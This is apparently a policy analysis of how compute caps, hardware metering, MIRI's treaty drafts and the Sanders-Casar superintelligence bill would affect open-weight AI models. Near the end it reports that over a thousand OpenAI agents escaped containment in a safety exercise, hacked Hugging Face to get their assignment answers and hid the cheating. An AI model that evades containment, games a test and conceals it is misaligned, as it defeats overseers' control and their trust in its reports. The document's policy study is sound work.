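Hardware might offer a way around the killswitch problem. Aguirre describes chips that meter the training or inference they perform. Each chip uses a secret cryptographic key to sign messages to a "governor", by default the company that sold it. The governor permits a certain amount of computation, after which the chip stops until it receives permission for more. The governor can therefore turn a model off by withholding permission. The system could require signatures from several governors so that no company or government could control the chips alone. Phones already use similar security features, which let Apple lock a stolen iPhone remotely.

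Metering might help open weights pass RT-3, although Aguirre does not propose it for that purpose. The switch would be in the hardware, so downloaders could not remove it by changing the software. If every chip able to run the model had a meter, anyone could still copy the weights, but no copy would run for long without permission.

The plan as written would not require regular permission to run Kimi K3. That requirement starts at clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and Kimi K3 runs on a few dozen processors at most. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many universities and small firms, and Aguirre defends the scheme partly by saying that it affects only a few large companies.

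Protecting privacy also conflicts with shutting down individual models. Aguirre says that the overseers could rely on usage data and never see the models. But then the governor cannot identify which model a chip is running, or switch off one model without stopping everything else on the machine. Recognising a particular model would require closer inspection, and even then a retrained copy would no longer match the original.

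A developer could get around this by encrypting the weights so that only metered chips can read them. But users could then inspect or change the model only as far as the chip allowed, which would remove much of the benefit of open weights. Malicious users could also do harm before anyone noticed and revoked their permission, so the model might still fail the condition on misuse. Metering could perhaps support supervised distribution, but it is unlikely to make ordinary downloads acceptable.

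### Counting a distilled model

Most rules count the computation a developer used to train the model. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected the result, going back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the computation for both the base model and the fine-tuning. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the total would include the computation for K3 and for the extra post-training.

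For a distilled model the count includes the training of the larger model that supplied the data. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a developer spends 10^23 FLOP training a small student on its outputs. The student's total is

$$2 \times 10^{26} + 10^{23} = 2.001 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

plus a little more for generating the outputs. It counts as slightly more than its teacher, even though its own training took a two-thousandth of the computation. If regulators set the compute safe harbour at 10^26, the highest level the plan permits, the student is over the limit. On its own training alone it would have been a thousand times under. A developer who wants to publish it has to argue that it is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.

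The rule closes a loophole in existing policies, which often leave out the compute used for distillation, artificial training data and reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that developers now rely much more on these other methods.

Still, the rule seems too blunt. A student model that learned only a little from its teacher is assigned the teacher's full count, just like one that learned nearly everything from it. The web makes this much worse because it contains a lot of text copied unedited from chatbots. On a strict reading, a model trained on that text has each chatbot's total added to its own. Three chatbots at 4 × 10^26 FLOP each would add 1.2 × 10^27, which would put even a tiny open model in the prohibited tier. Aguirre can hardly intend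 this, and regulators would need to set a minimum share of the training data below which a teacher doesn't count.

They would also need to know where the data came from. The owner of a hosted teacher may have logs of who collected its outputs. When the teacher is an open model running on someone's own machines, the student's developer may be the only person who knows.

### A cap that no known model has reached

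Aguirre set the training cap above every model of the time and wrote that a larger or smaller number might prove better. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above even 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released the month before the essay came out. There is no public evidence that any finished model has since passed 10^27 FLOP. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about half the cap, though companies rarely publish their figures.

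Meanwhile AI has become far more capable. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier. This is a problem for the cap and a bigger one for the safe harbour. If regulators had set the safe harbour's training limit at 10^26 FLOP, some of the best models in the world could have met it. The rule on distillation or the limit on inference speed might still have excluded Anthropic, but a threshold meant for small systems should not come this close to admitting the leading ones.

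Companies have enough hardware to exceed the cap. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, or roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, now due in January 2027, will use about the same amount. This is an outsider's guess, but it suggests that the cap may soon start to matter.

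By then it will permit much more than it did in 2025. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that if the most capable AI followed the same trend, a limit on computation would not be useful for very long. Over five years the factor is

$$2.5^{5} \approx 98$$

so regulators would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to about 10^25 FLOP just to keep the same abilities out of reach. An older projection by the think tank CNAS, which includes cheaper hardware, has the cost of a given capability falling about a thousandfold in five years. The international agency could keep lowering the cap, but each cut would have to come before somebody published a model that the new limit would have stopped.

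This is one reason that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to pick out models for closer examination, and using the results to help decide what safeguards they need. Aguirre's reporting threshold fits this advice, but the hard cap does not. Other measures of training also have problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing limits on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this score leaves out reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Aguirre's total at least includes the computation spent on reinforcement learning.

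Aguirre calls compute a very imperfect proxy and treats the cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. Unless the cap were quite low, it would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm. The tiers and liability are meant to address that risk. The cap hardly affects open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, with data up to 2024, found that almost half of the models above 10^23 FLOP had downloadable weights, and most of those were below 10^24 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the cap.

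Open release would therefore depend on how officials applied phrases such as "expert-level" and "easily be made to perform". Aguirre proposes that groups of companies, campaign groups and government agencies together write the definitions for the liability scheme. Large companies that sell hosted models could probably send the most staff, and they would be helping to decide when a competitor's free model counted as too dangerous to publish.

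## MIRI's 2025 treaty drafts: a low cap on training and limits on research

MIRI proposes a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, one-thousandth of Aguirre's. Its researchers chose that number in 2025, when developers had already published the weights of models trained with more compute than that. The cap is part of a proposed international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would also restrict AI research and put every sizeable group of AI chips under inspection. MIRI wants these restrictions to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

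### From a research agenda to a treaty

The treaty grew out of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The report sets out four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher favour building an "Off Switch", a set of technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders. Countries could then use it to halt frontier development together.

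In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) presented an early treaty draft with 16 articles, which let people keep up to eight H100-equivalents without supervision. The next version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. This draft has 15 articles and raises the limit to 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote, that is twice the number the book gives as clearly safe.

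The fullest version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came out in November. It kept the earlier numbers but changed who makes the decisions and how much research it restricts.

| | Draft published with the book | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | an agency with a 15-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | a council of the United States and China, each with a veto, which oversees a technical body |
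| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days | needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Exemptions for safe uses | two-thirds vote of the council | decision of the technical body, which either country can veto |
| Restricted research | anything that improves the methods behind frontier models, and all AI research outside machine learning | work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine inspections |
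| Amendments | no member state may object | the two-country council decides |

The November report's narrower research rule helps people who work with open models. The earlier draft restricted training methods designed for consumer hardware, and that restriction would have covered much of the research on adapting open models at home. The November report restricts such methods only if they would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities or get around the training limits.

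The new approval process hurts them, however. A slow agency's failure to respond no longer counts as approval, and a developer in France or India would need the consent of two foreign governments to train even a fairly small model. Scher and colleagues wanted few decision-makers so that the rules could change quickly. They also doubt that any agreement could work unless both leading AI powers join.

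MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* condenses the articles without changing the numbers. It adds that 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

### The thresholds and the sixteen chips

Under the November text, countries prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster must keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing AI models on them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit affects very few individuals. However, a copy of Kimi K3 needs about twenty such chips, so it could run only in a monitored facility.

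The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable, because a group that stays below it would need a very long time to train a forbidden model. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and training typically uses perhaps half of that, so 16 chips manage

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 = 8 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

At that speed, the two thresholds take

$$\frac{10^{22}}{8 \times 10^{15}} = 1.25 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{weeks} \qquad \frac{10^{24}}{8 \times 10^{15}} = 1.25 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 4\ \text{years}$$

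Scher and colleagues calculate times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the developer trains with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the calculation above. The agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer who switches to 8 bits reaches the same limit sooner.

Either way, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could easily exceed 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Reaching 10^24 would take too long to be practical for most people. Larger clusters are much faster, as the report's figures show. The last column gives the date by which countries are expected to have registered clusters of each size under the report's timetable.

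| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

This timetable contradicts the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The longer deadline is probably more realistic, but a cluster of just under 100 chips could train about six models at the 10^24 limit before it had to be registered. Scher admitted in the August talk that finding small data centres would be hard, and hoped that companies would mostly obey the law or that their employees would report them.

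At the declared facilities, inspectors have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model exchange very little. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would leave a chatbot service working but make large training runs very inefficient. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Scher describes the research on these methods as early-stage.

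### Why the cap is so low

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities until after training, and by then it may be too late. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why forecasts don't solve this. Companies can predict fairly well how a larger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they can't reliably say which abilities will come with the improvement. The predictions also depend on training methods and data staying the same.

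Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It says its own cap is also a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts.

The cap also has to allow for delay. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as capable as a 2025 model trained with

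$$10^{24} \times 3^{2} = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. MIRI believes that the recent rate is much faster than threefold. The cap is therefore less drastic than it looks, at least if research continues until the agreement starts.

MIRI's cap would still affect far more developers than Aguirre's. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars in late 2025, which a start-up or a large university can afford. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, and that both laws impose duties on developers instead of forbidding the training.

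Another reason to stop early is that limits on training are no longer enough once someone has trained a dangerous model. Governments would then also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. Inference would be especially hard to control for downloaded models.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could speed up work on superintelligence much. That view was reasonable then but is much less plausible now. AI handles most software development tasks, and the open models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of August 2025. A treaty drafted now might need limits on inference that the current text does not contain.

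A second reader objected that superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, which is about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could enforce a cap at that level. The objection applies to any plan based on compute. The restriction on research in MIRI's agreement is meant to keep anyone from finding such an efficient method.

### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think they are unavoidable here. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods, so if governments limit only the size of the runs, the methods will keep improving.

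Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year. To keep the same abilities out of unmonitored hands, inspectors would have to divide the chip limit by three each year as well. From a start of 16 H100-equivalents, after three and four years it would be

$$\frac{16}{3^{3}} \approx 0.6 \qquad \frac{16}{3^{4}} \approx 0.2$$

MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so in about four years inspectors would need to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were possible.

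Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to a study the report cites. That equals nearly two years of average progress. Regulators would see a steady decline in the computation needed and could lower the limits in time, but a jump might give them no warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so much less hardware than present methods that the chip limits would do little to restrict it.

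The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training it across many unmonitored sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. Officials would classify this research as either controlled, which they would monitor, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach, host or publish banned research.

The agreement allows and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. This exemption is hard to apply because developers of narrow and general models share many of their methods. A technique that halves the cost of training a medical model might do the same for a chatbot. Officials would have to decide whether to ban the technique, control it or allow it, and the researcher might not know their decision in advance.

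Checking that researchers comply is probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. In the talk, Scher called the methods a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure they would work. The methods also depend on humans doing the research. If AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to find out what the systems running on every large group of chips are working on, which Scher considers much harder.

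### What a developer could still publish

None of the 15 articles bans publishing weights. As written, the agreement would let a developer openly release a general-purpose model trained below the cap.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval, but this exempts only very weak models, since even Llama-3.2-1B took about five times as much compute.

Article IV requires developers to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts and to supply all the training code, access to all the data, and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the training site to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Either country's inspectors can refuse the run or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and can pause the run if the results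 are alarming.

These rules cover how a developer trains a model and don't mention what happens to it afterwards. Article XIII lets the technical body test finished models, but the stated purpose is to find out whether the thresholds need to change, not to approve releases. Other countries get access to the model only if its owner agrees, which suggests that the owner keeps control of the weights and may publish them.

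The inspectors' power to refuse training runs does leave room for a ban on open release in practice. Article IV does not give a complete list of acceptable reasons for refusal, so an inspector could approve a run only on condition that the weights stay private. If China wanted its companies to publish a model and the United States objected, American inspectors could stop the model from being trained. This is a possible use of the power, but MIRI does not recommend it.

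Article VIII could also restrict the release of weights, because it forbids publishing banned research and an open model's files reveal its design. This should not affect models from approved training runs, since inspectors have already checked their methods. The risk is greater for small models, which nobody checks, because their developers could publish a banned technique without realising it.

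### Post-training and exemptions

Post-training has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 need the same approval as other training. The lower limit is aimed mostly at models that exist before the agreement, because any further training of such a model counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using weights that are already public, but think governments can prevent large changes to them. For Kimi K3, which takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, the limit works out at

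$$\frac{10^{23}}{6.2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}$$

or about 160 billion. That is small next to Qwen3's 36 trillion, but ample for removing a model's safeguards. The limit would slow the growth of new abilities in existing models and do almost nothing about misuse of the abilities they already have.

The limits also apply to each training run separately, whereas Aguirre counts all the compute that went into a model. Someone could fine-tune an open model with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP and publish the result, and someone else could then do the same to the new version. Ten rounds would add nearly 10^23 FLOP without anyone asking permission. Read literally, the limits allow each round, though officials would surely object if they noticed. They could start counting the compute from a model's whole history, but they may have no way to learn that history for an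 open model that many people have modified.

Distillation is treated more leniently for the same reason. A developer could train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one that predates the agreement, and the larger model's computation would not count toward the cap. If inspectors found the technique on the approved list, open models below the cap could learn a good deal from the old frontier models.

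Some narrow models could go above the cap. The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. An exempt project can exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or be presumed approved for a smaller run. The text does not specify whether the developer may publish the weights, so this presumably depends on the terms of the exemption.

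The report mentions open weights directly only in a list of preparatory measures at the back. One of these is for the United States and China to agree on standards for open-weight models and their evaluation, to reduce the risk from biological and similar weapons. At this stage, then, Scher and colleagues propose testing open models rather than ending their release.

### The authors' answers to objections

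Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the powers they propose, such as central control of AI hardware and the tracking of researchers. They suggest keeping the powers narrow, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent. The November text also drops a line from the earlier draft that would have let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

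Their main reply is that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This should worry anyone who expects such a company to succeed, but the authors expect it to lose control. They also don't address a possibility that supporters of open weights care about, in which AI improves without reaching superintelligence and many people have good models of their own. In that case, the agreement would concentrate power more than the present course would.

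Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful new AI abilities, end the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In return, people would keep the AI they have and avoid a risk of extinction that many experts put at around 10%. In one 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Scher and colleagues point out that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks.

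That comparison is strong for anyone who accepts a figure near 10% and believes the agreement would reduce it substantially. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would think the agreement requires giving up far too much, and the report doesn't try to change that reader's mind. It says it won't fully defend its view of how hard it is to align an AI, or get it to pursue the goals its makers intend.

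Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on it, because nobody knows how long alignment will take and the agreement might expire with the problem unsolved. An agreement designed for decades can still end early. Governments would also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. Researchers would need either to trust the AI already or to get honest work out of one they don't trust, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely.

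They also doubt that society could build defences and adapt, as it has with most dangerous technologies. Some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have a temporary advantage. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built fit this worry well, though faster updates might have closed the gap they relied on. There is much less evidence for their stronger claim that at least one future technology will almost certainly be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

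A different complaint is that the agreement is too lenient. It doesn't require countries to destroy their chips, so a country that broke the rules might build superintelligence before others could react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can still use existing AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement, with military strikes as a last resort. They concede that this choice works best if the agreement starts soon.

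### How the halt would begin and end

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. The November report sketches six stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.

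In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely. The 2026 summary covers the same plan in less detail and ends with the breathing space the agreement would provide.

The first three stages don't stop developers from publishing weights. Companies could keep releasing stronger open models throughout the talks, and those models would stay in use afterwards. Developers who saw the cap coming would also have a good reason to publish early. A slow start is more realistic politically, but it makes the eventual cap less effective.

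The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

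These conditions appear in the report's discussion, not in the articles, so they would not be binding. Under the articles, the technical body can propose a higher cap at any time, but the United States and China can each veto it, so either government could keep the halt going after the other was satisfied. Even if both agreed to end it, the demand for strong controls on proliferation makes it doubtful that developers could publish the weights of the most capable models.

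## Bills and other treaty drafts with similar limits

MIRI's agreement is one of several texts that would limit open-weight models. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap in 2023. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a small American company, published an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a model bill for Congress. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. The newest text, and in some ways the harshest, is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

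| Text | Ban on publishing weights | Training cap | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty (2023) | no | 10^24 FLOP | regulation from 10^21 FLOP |
| Gladstone action plan (2024) | suggested for powerful models | yes, at a level a new agency would set | government permission above a lower threshold |
| Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | no | no | licences for the most worrying systems |
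| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | no | no | audits above a compute threshold, with a power to pause development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | not by name | temporary, from 10^25 FLOP | no listed dangerous traits; a charter; approval before deployment |

### The texts of 2023 to 2025

Miotti and Wasil chose the same cap that MIRI chose later, but their regulation starts at a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold. An H100 working at half its full speed performs about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a single chip would reach 10^21 FLOP in

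$$\frac{10^{21}}{5 \times 10^{14}} = 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

and anyone who rented one for a month might have had to deal with a regulator. The cap itself was less drastic for open models in 2023 than it would be now. Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which by the standard formula comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. One of the leading open models of that year would therefore just have fitted under the cap, while GPT-4 was about twenty times over it. By early 2025 the same number would have excluded DeepSeek-R1.

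Gladstone's cap was much higher. It asked Congress to outlaw training above a level chosen by a new federal agency, and suggested a level just above the models of the day, such as GPT-4. A company could then lawfully train a model as capable as GPT-4 and release its weights, which is probably why Gladstone also urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. This recommendation comes closer to a direct ban on open release than anything in the three better-known plans, but the State Department did not adopt Gladstone's plan as its own view.

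The Center for AI Policy's bill would have regulated AI through licences. A new agency would have sorted AI systems by level of concern, and developers of narrow tools such as weather forecasting could have claimed a quick exemption. The agency would also have had emergency powers to halt dangerous projects. The bill left the agency to decide whether to license an open release, but an agency that expected to use its emergency powers would have had a good reason to refuse, because it could not use them to stop copies that people had already downloaded.

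The treaty by Scholefield, Martin and Barten is the mildest of the group because developers could keep developing models above its compute threshold. Auditors would examine their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Auditing how well a company protects its weights from theft has no purpose if the company intends to publish them, so the institutes would have to waive that audit for open models or treat publication as a failure. The second choice would end open release above the threshold without an explicit ban.

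### What the Sanders-Casar act would ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office first announced the act on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which promised a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI. Sanders also pointed to a recent incident. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for publishing open weights, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating.

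The bill followed on September 23. It defines superintelligence as any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The sponsors' earlier one-page outline, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was stricter. It covered systems that merely match humans across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Undermining the US government also counted as a way of disempowering humanity. The modification clause would matter a good deal for open weights, because a developer would be responsible for what other people could turn a model into.

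Even the higher bar is vague in the same way as ControlAI's. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already beat an ordinary person at most written work, but no open model comes close to the best expert in each field. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proposal naive about the difficulty of benchmarking and worried that authoritarians could game the rules. The later wording doesn't remove the problem.

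The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters more for open weights than its ban on superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and says the bill lists six such characteristics. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

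Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of these traits, even inside their own organisation. Going by Stan's description, the sponsors' section-by-section summary uses softer language, listing self-modification as a warning sign. But Casar, too, described the provision to reporters as a ban.

### The pause and the charters

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same figure as in ControlAI's training licence. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked AI regulation could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department's posts empty.

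While the pause lasted, American developers could not train new models above the threshold, open or hosted. They could still train models the size of DeepSeek-R1, provided the results showed none of the forbidden traits. The pause's effect on people who adapt existing models is less clear. A start-up in Texas might, for example, download a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it with 10^20. The start-up's own training would be a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, but the model it was adapting would be above the threshold. If the department counted compute the way Aguirre does, this would be advanced AI development and the start-up would have to stop.

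After the pause, developers would have to submit a plan before they start work on an advanced system and get final approval before they deploy it to the public. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a charter from the department. The charter requirement would probably cover American cloud firms that sell access to a large open model they did not help train.

These rules don't single out weights, and the department could in principle approve an open release, but its other duties make this unlikely. Sanders and Casar want it to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. It couldn't do either with copies that people had already downloaded, so before approving a release, officials would have to be sure they would never want to reverse the decision.

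### Publishing a model and keeping a copy

An American developer who publishes the weights of a model with a forbidden trait would break the law at least twice, by developing the model and by deploying it. Hosting the model or using it privately would also break the law, so publication adds little to the offence. But a company that hosts a model might avoid the prohibition by arguing that its "system" includes the filters around the model, and that the system doesn't display an ability to hack because the filters block every attempt. That argument might fail, particularly if testers get past the filters. A publisher of open weights can't make it at all, because downloaders can leave the filters out. Although the prohibition is written to apply equally to everyone, it could therefore restrict open models more than hosted ones, which its sponsors probably didn't intend.

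The word "possess" takes the act much further than the three main plans, none of which makes it an offence in itself to have a copy of a model. Under the act, a university that keeps GLM-5.3 on its servers would possess a system that built working attacks on Firefox. So would a hobbyist with the file on a hard disk, even one without the hardware to run it.

Since the strongest open models are Chinese, most of the burden would fall on those who hold copies rather than on developers. The United States can't easily prosecute Moonshot, but Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and keeps copies of many models for others to download. Hugging Face would have to determine which of them display a forbidden trait, including thousands of modified versions that nobody has tested. The easiest way to comply would be to remove every capable general-purpose model. That would end most ordinary access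 to open weights in the United States, even though the bill has no rule about publishing them.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to Reason, the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. A person who downloads K3.1 Pro after reading its score on Moonshot's exploitation tasks could hardly claim ignorance, while someone who downloads an untested model for translation probably could. This rewards the wrong developers, because when a company tests its open model carefully and publishes the results, its users know more about the risks and are easier to prosecute.

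A prosecutor seems very unlikely to seek close to 20 years for a student with a copy of GLM-5.3, but the student would still be relying on the prosecutor's judgment.

Deleting the model file would presumably be enough to comply. Removing the trait while keeping the model would be much harder. Moonshot managed to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking skill only modestly, and programming skill may be impossible to separate from the ability to speed up AI research.

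### Whether the act outlaws existing AI

Reason's main objection is that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, because of what later AI might do. It cites the press release introducing the bill, in which the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are on the bill's list of forbidden traits, so the leading companies' current models would be illegal by the sponsors' description.

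The trait concerning AI research covers systems that automate the work or greatly accelerate it. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that people could debate whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But a system that automates the research is covered regardless.

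Reason is right about the text, and the problem goes beyond frontier models. As quoted, the ban on precursor traits has no compute threshold. Almost any chatbot, including open models small enough to run on a laptop, can deceive a human if a user tells it to play a con artist. A court might well decide that such a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence, which would spare the small models but might not spare K3.1 Pro.

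Neither sponsor appears to have answered Reason directly. On the day they introduced the bill, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His statement about the pause is true, because the pause has a threshold, but it doesn't address the traits. The duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities is a better answer, because it suggests that the sponsors expect the department to have existing systems altered and returned to use rather than scrap them all. That could work for some hosted models, if anyone can find a way to remove the capabilities. For downloaded copies, somebody would have to produce a cleaned version of each model, and people would then have to delete the original.

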